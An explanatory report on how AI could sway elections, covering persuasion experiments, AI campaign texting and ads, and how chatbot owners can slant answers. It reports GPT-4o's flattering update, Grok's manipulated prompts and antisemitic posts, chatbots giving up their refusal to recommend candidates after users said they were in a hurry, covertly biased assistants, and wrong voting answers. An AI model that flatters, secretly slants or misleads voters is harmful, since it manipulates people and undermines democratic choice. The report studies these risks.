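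YouTube, by comparison, estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, which would yield 21,000 votes. The two methods have similar yields per person shown an advertisement, at one vote in about 2,300 for the chatbot and one in 2,000 for the video, under assumptions that favour the chatbot. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports almost the same prices and the same doubt about scale, based on the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*.

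### What ordinary campaign contact does

For decades, campaigns have tested their methods in field experiments. A campaign randomly picks which voters to contact, then compares their votes, or what they say about their votes, with those of similar people it left alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 such studies of American campaigns and added nine new ones. Its best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Among studies of contact in the last two months before an election, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points, or one vote for every 800 people contacted. The most optimistic reading of the data was one vote for every 175.

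The nine new studies are the most informative for AI because they tested conversation. In 2015 and 2016, canvassers from Working America, an organisation that campaigns on economic issues, visited voters at home, asked which issue mattered most to them and explained the candidates' records on it. On average, these conversations did not change how people voted. This was not because voters missed the message, since the canvassers delivered it in person, or because they were tired of being canvassed, since most had received no other visit of the kind.

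Kalla and Broockman explain this by what voters already know by the autumn. The ballot shows each candidate's party, the news has carried both sides' arguments for weeks, and voters have mostly heard what a canvasser adds and chosen not to retain it. If they are right, contact should work better where voters can't rely on party labels, and it seems to. The average effect was 3.2 pp in ballot-measure campaigns and 4.5 pp in primaries, although the primary studies vary so much that the range around their average includes zero. Contact also appeared to work in general elections when it came more than two months before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but in studies that measured it again later, the effect had gone.

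Lin and colleagues ran their American chatbot experiment about two months before the 2024 election and measured preferences immediately after the conversation. Ordinary campaign contact also looks effective under similar conditions. The chatbot effects may be real and larger than those of ordinary contact, but a shift in survey answers in early September is poor evidence of a changed vote in November.

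AI could widen one exception in the field evidence. Working America ran large experiments early in the campaign to find groups of voters who responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on those groups. These voters stayed persuadable until election day. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* that in one state this brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. The method did not find such voters in every election, and it took money and expertise that few campaigns have. A chatbot that holds thousands of conversations a day could run such tests far more cheaply, although the campaign would still need a separate survey to learn how people intended to vote.

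### Getting sympathisers to act

Voting is an action, but until recently almost all the evidence on AI persuasion concerned attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports experiments in which 14,779 British adults each talked for about seven minutes with a current AI model, either about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or about something neutral. Anyone who then agreed to sign had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

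In the first experiment the persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 pp, and in the second, with a new set of instructions for the models, by 19.7 pp. People also donated about 8 pence more of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition. The team found these results similar to, and often larger than, the effects of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages in earlier randomised studies of petition signing, though those studies differ widely from one another.

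More surprisingly, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the second experiment's eight persuasion strategies it was 0.18, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to gain signatures (16.2 percentage points). Letting the model combine every technique gained the most signatures (23.7 points), followed by helping people plan exactly how they would act (21.2 points). How much people felt they had learned closely predicted attitude change but did not predict signing.

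Those correlations compare averages across conditions, so they do not rule out that people whose opinions move are more likely to act. With only eight strategies, an observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from clearly negative to strongly positive. The strategies also differed little in the signatures they gained, so a relationship with opinion change would be hard to detect. The safer conclusion is that chatbots that shift opinion more may not get more people to act.

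A further analysis suggests why. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. The team had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but it fits an old distinction in campaigning between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. People who already agree with a petition don't need persuading. They just haven't got round to signing, and a link at the end of a conversation lets them do it immediately.

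In an election, a chatbot could be more useful for mobilising supporters than for converting opponents. Converting a rival's voter changes the margin by two votes, while turning out a supporter who would have stayed at home changes it by one. But in field experiments, campaigns convert almost no one late in a general election, though they can raise turnout. Sympathisers are also more likely to answer a candidate's message. And the effect need not last for weeks if the supporter can vote early or request a postal ballot during the conversation.

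Signing a petition takes a minute, however, and participants were paid for their attention. Voting can involve registering, travelling and queuing. The effect on signing is therefore an upper limit for the effect on turnout, which is probably much smaller.

### How many conversations a close state takes

If 5 million people vote in a state and one candidate leads 50.5% to 49.5%, the lead is 50,000 votes. Each voter who switches from the leader to the challenger narrows it by two votes, so about 25,000 switches would close the gap.

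Suppose 1 in 25 of the leader's supporters switches after talking to the challenger's chatbot, and a third of those switches last a month, which matches the fading in earlier experiments. The challenger then needs 75 conversations for each lasting switch and 1.9 million in total, which means reaching three in every four of the leader's supporters.

Getting them to talk is harder still. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs AI texting for campaigns, told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that it had sent over 3 million messages in the 2026 campaign and held over 35,000 conversations, about one for every 86 texts. In symbols,

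switches = texts × reply rate × switching rate × share that lasts

and 25,000 = texts × 0.0117 × 0.04 × 0.33 gives about 160 million texts, or more than 60 for every supporter of the leader. A West Virginia congressional campaign got a better rate, some 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, which would bring the total down to about 108 million. The Meta advertisement that offered a dollar had drawn at least one message from about 1.2% of the people who saw it, so two quite different ways of inviting strangers to talk to a chatbot produced almost the same response.

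Timing and opposition change the total a great deal.

| Situation | Conversations needed | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| A month before the vote, a third of switches last | 1,875,000 | 161 million |
| The last week, nothing fades | 625,000 | 54 million |
| The last week, and the leader's chatbot holds half as many conversations | 1,250,000 | 107 million |
| The last week, and the leader's chatbot holds just as many | No number is enough | No number is enough |

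The last row assumes that both chatbots are equally persuasive, so the leader wins over as many voters as the challenger does, and the margin stays at 50,000 even if both sides send millions of messages. The margin then changes only if one side has more conversations with voters than the other. A campaign could gain this advantage by adopting the technique a few months before its rival, and so could a company whose own chatbot the voters already use.

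Contacting voters in the last week avoids the fading, but the field experiments also found that ordinary contact close to a general election has hardly any effect, even on the day. At their best guess of one vote per 800 contacts, the campaign in the example would need 20 million conversations, or four for every voter in the state. At their most optimistic figure, it would need 4.4 million, still well above the number of people who support the leader.

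In the Nature experiment on the 2024 election, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a preference scale, which doesn't necessarily mean that 1 in 25 changed their vote. If 25 Trump supporters who put themselves at 10 all move to 14, the average rises by 4 points and Harris gains no votes. If one of 25 supporters moves from 0 to 100 and the rest don't move, the average also rises by 4 points, but she gains one vote.

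People's stated voting intentions give a second check. Among everyone who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, the share who would vote for her rose by 2.1 percentage points. The equivalent rise for Trump was 1.4 points. If half of each group had started on the other side and every new supporter came from that half, about 1 in 24 opponents would have switched to Harris and 1 in 36 to Trump. Some of the gain must have come from undecided people, whose support moves the margin by one vote instead of two. So 1 in 25 is near the highest rate that the American data support, and it applies to volunteers who finished a paid conversation. Because that rate is an upper bound on how well the chatbot works, 160 million texts is closer to a minimum. The shifts of about 10 points in Canada and Poland would support a rate of at most 1 in 10, which still means 64 million texts.

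Texting each of the leader's 2.5 million supporters once in the final week would start about 29,500 conversations and persuade about 1,200 people to switch sides. That would cut a lead of 50,000 votes by only 2,400, though elections are occasionally decided by fewer votes than that.

The challenger would run out of willing listeners long before running out of money. At the price Chen and colleagues paid per conversation, 1.9 million conversations would cost between $4.5 million and $7 million. Advertisers spent over $112 million on the Texas Senate race in less than three weeks of September 2026, according to *2026 Elections* (2026) by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising.

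Mobilisation has the same problem in a milder form. The challenger would need 50,000 supporters who would otherwise not have voted. Lin and colleagues' chatbots raised the stated likelihood of voting among their own side's supporters by about 2.5 points. If turnout rose by that much, closing the gap would take 2 million conversations, no fewer than conversion would. At the petition study's smaller effect of 12.8 percentage points, it would take about 390,000. Mobilising would take far fewer conversations than converting only if the effect on turnout is closer to the effect on petition signing than to the effect on survey answers, and nobody has yet tested that with a chatbot and real turnout records.

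### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 tried AI texting in earnest, though one consultant told CBS News that they were still at the experimental stage. A campaign loads its speeches, press releases and policy pages into a system built on a large language model, which texts voters and can converse with those who reply. Vendors restrict the model to the campaign's own material, and Vector has a second bot check each answer before it goes out. These precautions may make the bots less persuasive if large numbers of factual claims move opinion. Vector also trains its bots in deep canvassing, one of the weaker techniques in the *Science* experiments.

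Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said that between 10% and 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. By the firm's numbers, that would be 3,500 to 7,000 people from 3 million texts. Reply counts don't measure how anyone voted, and Vector has an interest in the figures because it sells the service.

The texting may be more useful for sorting voters than for changing their minds. Convos.ai, another vendor, scores each person who talks to its bot from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for someone ready to work for the campaign. The campaign receives the score and, in some cases, the full transcript. This gives it a list of sympathisers to get to the polls and what each of them cares about, which suits the strength found in the petition experiments. Ace Parsi, the Democrat whose West Virginia campaign sent the 23,000 texts, planned to have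 volunteers phone people afterwards, and he personally called many of those who disagreed with him.

People dislike the idea of political campaigns using chatbots to talk to them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey experiment conducted in February and March 2026 with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants named an issue that mattered to them, then imagined that a campaign on the other side wanted to talk to them about it. They were randomly assigned to a human or a chatbot, and to a campaign that aimed to inform or to persuade. On seven-point scales, people rated the chatbot version less acceptable by more than half a point in both countries. It lowered their opinion of the organisation behind it by about as much, and made them keener to avoid campaigns in future. An open aim to persuade had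 similar effects and felt like more of a threat to their freedom. Using a chatbot to persuade was no worse than the two effects added together, and in Britain it was often milder.

The chatbot did not, however, make people less willing to take part. Their average willingness was near the middle of the scale in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with reply rates of 1% or 2% and shows that responses to an imagined invitation are a poor guide for campaigns to responses to a real one. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot than to a human. This gives some support to the claim by Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a Democratic-aligned group, that a chatbot can reach voters who would never talk to an organiser at the door.

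The penalty for using AI probably falls more on a campaign's reputation and its next message than on the conversation itself, which matters if the campaign plans to text the same person dozens of times. Concealing the AI would avoid the penalty until somebody noticed, and most American states do not require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, chatbots that posed as human were no more persuasive than those that did not.

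### The AI-made advertisements

Far more money went into AI-made advertisements. In May 2026, Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on them at $19.7 million or more. NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) reports that the total had reached $137 million across 220 advertisements by October, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 campaign. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* gives a post-election estimate of at least $187 million. The researchers find these advertisements through news coverage, disclaimers and trained student coders, and only 27% of those found by October carried a disclaimer, so all the totals are undercounts.

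Even so, $187 million is under 2% of the $11.6 billion forecast for all political advertising that year in TV Technology's *2026 Election Cycle to Hit Record $11.6 Billion Ad Spend*. AI mainly lowered the cost of making an advertisement. Fred Davis, a campaign ad maker, put the price of one generated scene at about $200,000, compared with $2 million to film it, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Television stations and platforms charge the same to show an advertisement whether or not AI made it, so cheaper production does little to help it reach viewers.

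The advertisements used AI for everything from invisible touch-ups to invented content. IBTimes UK describes a video by the Republican Senate campaign committee in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reads out his old tweets and adds comments he never made. Republican candidates and groups paid for about four-fifths of the advertisements. In Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), the Wesleyan researchers speculated that the reason may be that Democrats are more inclined to favour regulating campaigns.

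More than 90% of the $187 million supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists from both parties told KPBS that the advertisements had not been pivotal or even memorable, and some blamed their absurdity. Their opinion is informed and may be right, but the defeats don't prove it. Campaigns tend to spend most where they expect a close race or fear losing. Democrats were also advertising heavily. Between 28 September and 11 October, $196 million of Senate advertising supported them, compared with $267 million for Republicans. A candidate who lost by two points might have lost by three without the AI advertisements, or might have won if the same money had been spent on filmed ones.

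Ken Paxton's supporters ran an AI-made video of his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won the Texas Republican primary. The video could have helped, since field experiments suggest that advertising is most likely to work in primaries, but his win doesn't show that it did, because dozens of other things also influenced the race. To get firmer evidence, a campaign would have to show an AI-made advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and a filmed one with the same script in others, and then compare the vote.

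New York University's Center on Technology Policy has suggested that such advertisements are better at mobilising supporters and raising money than at changing votes, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026). The petition experiments make this plausible, though they tested conversations, not videos. If so, counting only switched voters would miss most of the advertisements' effect.

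In a survey by the AAPC Foundation, 73% of voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make images or video with AI, and 95% objected to fabricating an opponent's words. Talarico ended his advertisements with the line "Made by humans, not A.I." He beat Paxton, but that win is no better evidence about the effect of AI advertising than the Republican defeats are.

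## Chatbots and AI search as sources of political information

Vector's texting bots got one reply for about every 86 messages. A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't need a list of phone numbers, because people start the conversations themselves and wait for the answers. It can reach voters at no extra cost, while a campaign has to pay for their attention. But users choose the subject, so to influence people who only ask for recipes, the company has to bring politics into unrelated conversations, which they are likely to notice.

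### How many people ask about politics

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. In the United States, 49% of adults used a chatbot by February 2026 and 24% used one daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). ChatGPT led with 44% of adults, followed by Google's Gemini with 24%, while Grok had 8%. AI also reaches people who don't use chatbots, since 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

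In mid-October 2026, three weeks before the midterms, only 8% of adults said they were using chatbots to find election information, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Most of them wanted to know where candidates stood (76%) or whether something they had heard was accurate (71%), while 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. Use was more common among people under 50 (11%) than among older people (4%), who generally vote at higher rates.

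Other surveys give higher figures because their questions are broader or are about plans. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites a September survey by the AAPC Foundation, which found that about one in five voters consulted chatbots about election news and voting. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to ask chatbots for political information. British figures are close to Pew's. *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 9% of British respondents had used chatbots for political information and 4.5% to help decide their vote. Another 14.1% said they would be open to doing so in future.

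Records of real conversations don't depend on what people remember or admit. Jonathan Nagler of New York University studied two collections of them, one from Grok and one from ChatGPT users who had donated their conversations, and found that between 5% and 18% of queries were political (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). Most of the political questions were factual, and few were requests for a judgment such as whom to vote for. Neither collection represents the public. Grok is built into X, where many people follow the news, and people who donate their conversations may differ from those who don't.

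Search summaries probably reach more voters than political chats do, but they have less room to persuade, because a reader sees one short text and cannot argue with it. But people who saw a summary clicked on an ordinary search result 8% of the time, compared with 15% when there was no summary, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*. More of them therefore finish their search having read only the search company's account of the subject.

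### Where an owner or a government can change the answers

A chatbot's answer depends on several choices that its owner makes long before, or moments before, the user types a question.

A company that makes a chatbot can shape its answers in several ways. It can change the training data, the text from which the model learns language and most of its facts, but it then has to train a new model, which takes months. In post-training, the company rewards some kinds of reply and discourages others, so it can give an existing model a new manner or a political leaning in days or weeks. An employee can rewrite the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before a conversation, in minutes. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and the company can set the search software to favour or ignore particular sites. The company also decides which questions the chatbot should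 refuse to answer.

| What the company changes | How | Time until users see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Trains a new model on different text | Months |
| Post-training | Rewards different replies and tests the result | Days to weeks |
| System prompt | Edits the standing instructions | Minutes to hours |
| Sources | Favours or blocks websites in the search step | Hours |
| Refusals | Adds a filter, or uses the prompt or post-training | Hours for a filter or prompt |

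A government can use each of these too, by owning the company, regulating it or being a customer the company wants to keep. Outsiders with no influence over the company can still publish large amounts of text in the hope that it ends up in the training data or search results.

Instructions alone can change a model's politics a great deal. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues made liberal and conservative versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by adding a short text to the start of each message. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales. The neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none.

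Chatbots' refusals to recommend candidates are a weak safeguard because users can easily get around them. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* describes a test before the midterms in which reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI listed candidates to match the politics of the liberal and conservative voters, and only Gemini still refused. The lists followed the voters' stated preferences, so the test found no slant of the companies' own, but the companies control what goes into the recommendations.

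AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose their sources, Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University told NPR. Outsiders mostly have to infer any slant from the answers.

### The GPT-4o and Grok episodes

Two companies have shown by accident how fast such changes reach users. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became so flattering that it praised plainly bad ideas. OpenAI edited the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

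OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers felt that its manner was slightly off, and the company released it anyway. User ratings are a poor guard against political slant, since people may enjoy talking to a chatbot that is misleading them. Flattery by itself doesn't favour any candidate, because it reinforces what each user already believes. An owner who wanted to move voters in one direction would have to overcome this effect.

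On 14 May 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that early that morning someone had changed the prompt without authorisation to dictate an answer on a political topic. The company removed the change and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

In July xAI itself changed Grok's instructions to permit "politically incorrect" claims, and Grok then produced racist and antisemitic posts, as Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) note in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Some of the posts on 8 July praised Hitler. xAI apologised and said that the faulty code behind the posts had been running for 16 hours. Later that week, users of the new Grok 4 found that it searched for Musk's posts before answering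 questions about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and xAI changed the prompt again.

These episodes show that an owner can alter a chatbot's politics within a day. They provide less evidence about whether an owner could do so secretly. Grok's users noticed the May change within hours because the bot talked about South Africa to people who had asked about baseball. An instruction to mention one candidate's achievements first would have drawn far less attention.

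### State influence on models

China has required chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023. Under a February 2024 technical standard, companies should test their models on at least 500 questions that the models are supposed to refuse, and the models should refuse at least 95% of them. The models should also refuse no more than 5% of a list of questions that they ought to answer. This second limit discourages companies from avoiding politics altogether, which would make the censorship more obvious.

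The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre has an interest in the comparison, but DeepSeek's refusals to answer are easy to reproduce. Others can also remove them when a company publishes its model for anyone to modify. In February 2025, less than a month after DeepSeek released R1, the American AI search company Perplexity released a version with further post-training to remove the censorship.

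A Chinese model does not necessarily favour Beijing's position on every subject, and on some subjects Beijing may not have a position. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on false or misleading claims about American elections, such as stories of vote tampering. All six usually rejected the claims, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. The study was done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation.

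Russia has had to try to influence chatbots from outside the companies that make them. A network of websites known as Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers. In March 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found such claims in about 5% of answers, mostly on obscure subjects where the chatbots had few other sources. NewsGuard had based its questions on claims the network was already spreading, which may explain much of the difference.

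Researchers call these thinly covered subjects data voids. Outside propagandists have limited influence because few people ask about obscure claims, and on major news stories hundreds of other sources compete with the planted ones. But a race for county commissioner is also a data void. Several voters told NPR that they used chatbots for such races, and some blamed the decline of local newspapers. The earlier experiments also suggested that people are easier to persuade about candidates they know little about.

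By the 2026 midterms, campaigns and influence operations were writing web pages for chatbots to pick up and repeat, according to NPR. The practice is called generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of raising a website's search ranking. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, found that chatbots generally cited less trustworthy sites when asked about opponents' attacks on a candidate. All the chatbots it tested also commonly cited betting markets when asked who was winning, so a large bet on a thinly traded race could move the odds and appear in the answers as if it were a change in the polls.

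A company's own platforms can benefit in the same way. De la Fuente and colleagues found that only Meta's chatbot tended to cite social media, particularly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Answers with those citations were no less accurate than the others. Chatbots from different companies can thus differ considerably in the sources they cite, but the finding does not show that Meta meant to promote any view.

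In an executive order of 23 July 2025, President Trump told US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to put it into their purchasing policies. Companies can meet much of the requirement by describing their models' instructions and tests, and the order does not apply to the chatbots they sell to the public. But a company that finds it expensive to maintain two versions may give everyone the one the government accepts. Supporters see the order as protection against slant from the companies, but it also lets the government of the day influence what counts as neutral.

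### Assistants with a hidden slant

The persuasion experiments described earlier used chatbots that argued openly for a side. An owner who wanted to influence users without losing them would more likely bias an assistant that people use for ordinary tasks, and a few experiments have tested biased assistants of this kind.

Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without telling them that it might be biased. In one task, people learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They used the bot like a search engine, and 81% began by asking what the subject was. People who talked to a biased bot generally moved towards its side, even when it was the opposite of their own. The exceptions were mostly cases where people already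 agreed with the bot, or where the neutral bot moved people as far as the biased one.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. After about five exchanges on average, Democrats with the conservative bot had cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal bot had raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The bots used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different topics. The conservative bot, for example, spoke more about safety and security. This kind of slant is hard to prove because each sentence may be defensible.

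About 54% of the people with a biased bot said afterwards that it was biased, and the researchers found no sign that those who noticed were influenced less. The 54% figure is hard to interpret because guessing between yes and no would give about the same result. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest protective effect from noticing the bias, and the experiment did not test whether the shifts lasted.

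Writing assistants can influence people who never ask a question. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that suggested arguments for one side. The suggestions changed what those people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

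Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues ran a larger follow-up with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances*, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, people wrote an essay on standardised testing in schools while a model suggested phrases that favoured testing. They ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. That would be a little under 12.5 points on a 0–100 scale, similar to the effect of an openly persuasive conversation. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. People who only read the same arguments as a list moved less, so writing alongside the model seems to matter.

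Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions on the death penalty, fracking and two other issues weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's views had changed. They did not check whether the effect lasted.

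AI summaries can also be slanted without anyone intending it. Shu and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's version, and others read factually accurate versions by GPT-4o with a default, liberal or conservative framing. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), opinions on related issues averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default summary, 3.67 after the liberal one and 3.36 after the conservative one. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservative readers.

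The default shift is 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale, much less than an openly persuasive conversation produces. It measures the difference between GPT-4o and Wikipedia, so it can't show which is closer to neutral. But it came from an accurate text about a century-old strike, and readers had no reason to be on their guard. As with repeated conversations, these experiments did not test whether the effects of many small exposures add up.

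### Wrong answers about how to vote

A chatbot can also affect an election by giving people the wrong deadline or polling place. In 2024, the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson found that half of the election answers from five leading models were inaccurate, according to Northeastern University's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*.

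Accuracy has since improved, but estimates vary with the grading. Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that answers to most questions about the time, place and manner of voting were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models about voting in ten states and graded more strictly, marking an answer down if it left out a step that a voter needed. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete. Meta's model scored 61% and twice gave the wrong date for election day.

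The researchers chose states with recent or disputed changes to their rules, so the error rates they found are probably higher than the national average. They also asked each question only once, although a model can answer differently each time.

In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting were outdated or inaccurate and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, according to NPR. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic, Claude's maker, objected that some of the testing used a channel for software developers, where some of its safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit replied that it had also tested the ordinary website and got similar results.

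Pew found that 40% of people who used chatbots for the election, or about 3.2% of adults, asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. If each of them asked one question and 5.9% got a misleading answer, roughly one adult in 530 would have been misled. Most of those people would still have voted, and nothing suggests that the errors mainly affected one party's voters. A chatbot operator could target a rival party's voters, for instance by giving wrong deadlines in its strongest counties. But a false deadline is easy to check against the official one, so this would be riskier than slightly changing the emphasis of answers about candidates.

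### How far a slanted chatbot could move a margin

Suppose 8% of voters ask a chatbot about the election, half of them oppose the candidate its owner favours, and 1 in 25 of those switches to that candidate. Then 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.16% of voters change sides, which moves the margin by twice that, or about 0.3 percentage points.

In the earlier example of a state with 5 million voters and a lead of 50,000, that is 8,000 switches, which cuts the lead by 16,000 votes. This is several times more than a campaign could gain by texting each of the leader's supporters once, and the owner pays for no messages. It would still not change the result, because a quarter of all voters would have to ask before the lead disappeared.

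| Who asks or reads | Share of voters | Opponents who switch | Change in the margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's users, if they ask about the election as often as other chatbot users | 1.3% | 1 in 25 | 0.05 |
| Everyone who wants voting suggestions | 3.2% | 1 in 25 | 0.13 |
| Everyone who asks a chatbot, on Pew's figure | 8% | 1 in 25 | 0.32 |
| Everyone who asks, on the AAPC Foundation's figure | 20% | 1 in 25 | 0.8 |
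| Every chatbot user | 49% | 1 in 25 | 2.0 |
| Every reader of AI search summaries, with a weaker effect | 60% | 1 in 100 | 0.6 |

The 8% row assumes that one owner controls every chatbot. ChatGPT alone comes close to that reach, because almost nine in ten chatbot users use it. The 1-in-25 rate is also generous, since it comes from openly persuasive chatbots and most election questions are factual. Only the last row uses a lower rate, and that rate is a guess, because no experiment has measured how people vote after reading a slanted search summary. The fading of persuasive effects matters less here than for a texting campaign, because many people look up candidates just before they vote.

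Wider use of a chatbot would give its owner more influence, but it would also bring more scrutiny. If 8% of American adults ask chatbots for political information, about 21 million people see the answers and can save or share them. Journalists and rival campaigns have more reason to test a chatbot that 20% of voters consult than one that 2% consult, and the midterms already prompted at least four separate tests.

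Testing a chatbot for political bias takes little effort. Suppose a neutral chatbot is asked many times to compare two candidates and favours each in half of its answers. If its owner tilts it so that 60% of answers favour one candidate, a tester needs about 200 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a tilt to 52% takes about 4,900 answers. Detecting a chatbot that argued for the same side every time, as those behind the 1 in 25 figure did, would take about ten.

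An owner could make a slant harder to detect. De la Fuente and colleagues used new accounts, and for five of the six models they used the developers' channel, which may carry different instructions from the public app. Their results would not have shown a slant that applied only to long-standing users in one state. Because chatbots with personal memory normally give different people different answers, testers would need thousands of ordinary users to donate their conversations. But such targeting takes more work than editing a prompt, and more employees would know about it. An owner could also wait until the last week before an election, when testers have little time to collect answers and publish them.

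Even a clear statistical result would not prove intent, since GPT-4o's default summaries leaned one way without any instruction to do so. But voters may not need proof of intent to become wary. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT persuaded participants less after they were led to believe it was biased against their party. By contrast, the warnings in the writing experiment failed, which may be because people are less suspicious of bias in general than of bias against their own side, or because a suggestion that appears while they are writing is harder to resist than an argument. If the first explanation is right, exposing the slant would hurt the chatbot's owner most among the other side's supporters, whose votes it was meant to win.

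## What happens when a platform changes its feed ranking

A chatbot's owner has to wait for people to ask about politics, but a social network's owner can show them political posts as soon as they open the app, because users read whatever its software has put at the top. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X all work this way.

### How a feed scores a post

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, so its feed is the easiest to describe. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers recent posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the number at about 1,700 in the code that X released in September 2025. A model then estimates how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it or react in some other way, such as blocking the author. The notes that X (2026) published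 with its newer code give the formula for combining these estimates:

score = sum of (weight of an action × probability of that action)

Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. The software adjusts the scores of posts from strangers, marks down repeated posts by one author, and shows the user the highest-scoring posts that pass its spam and violence filters.

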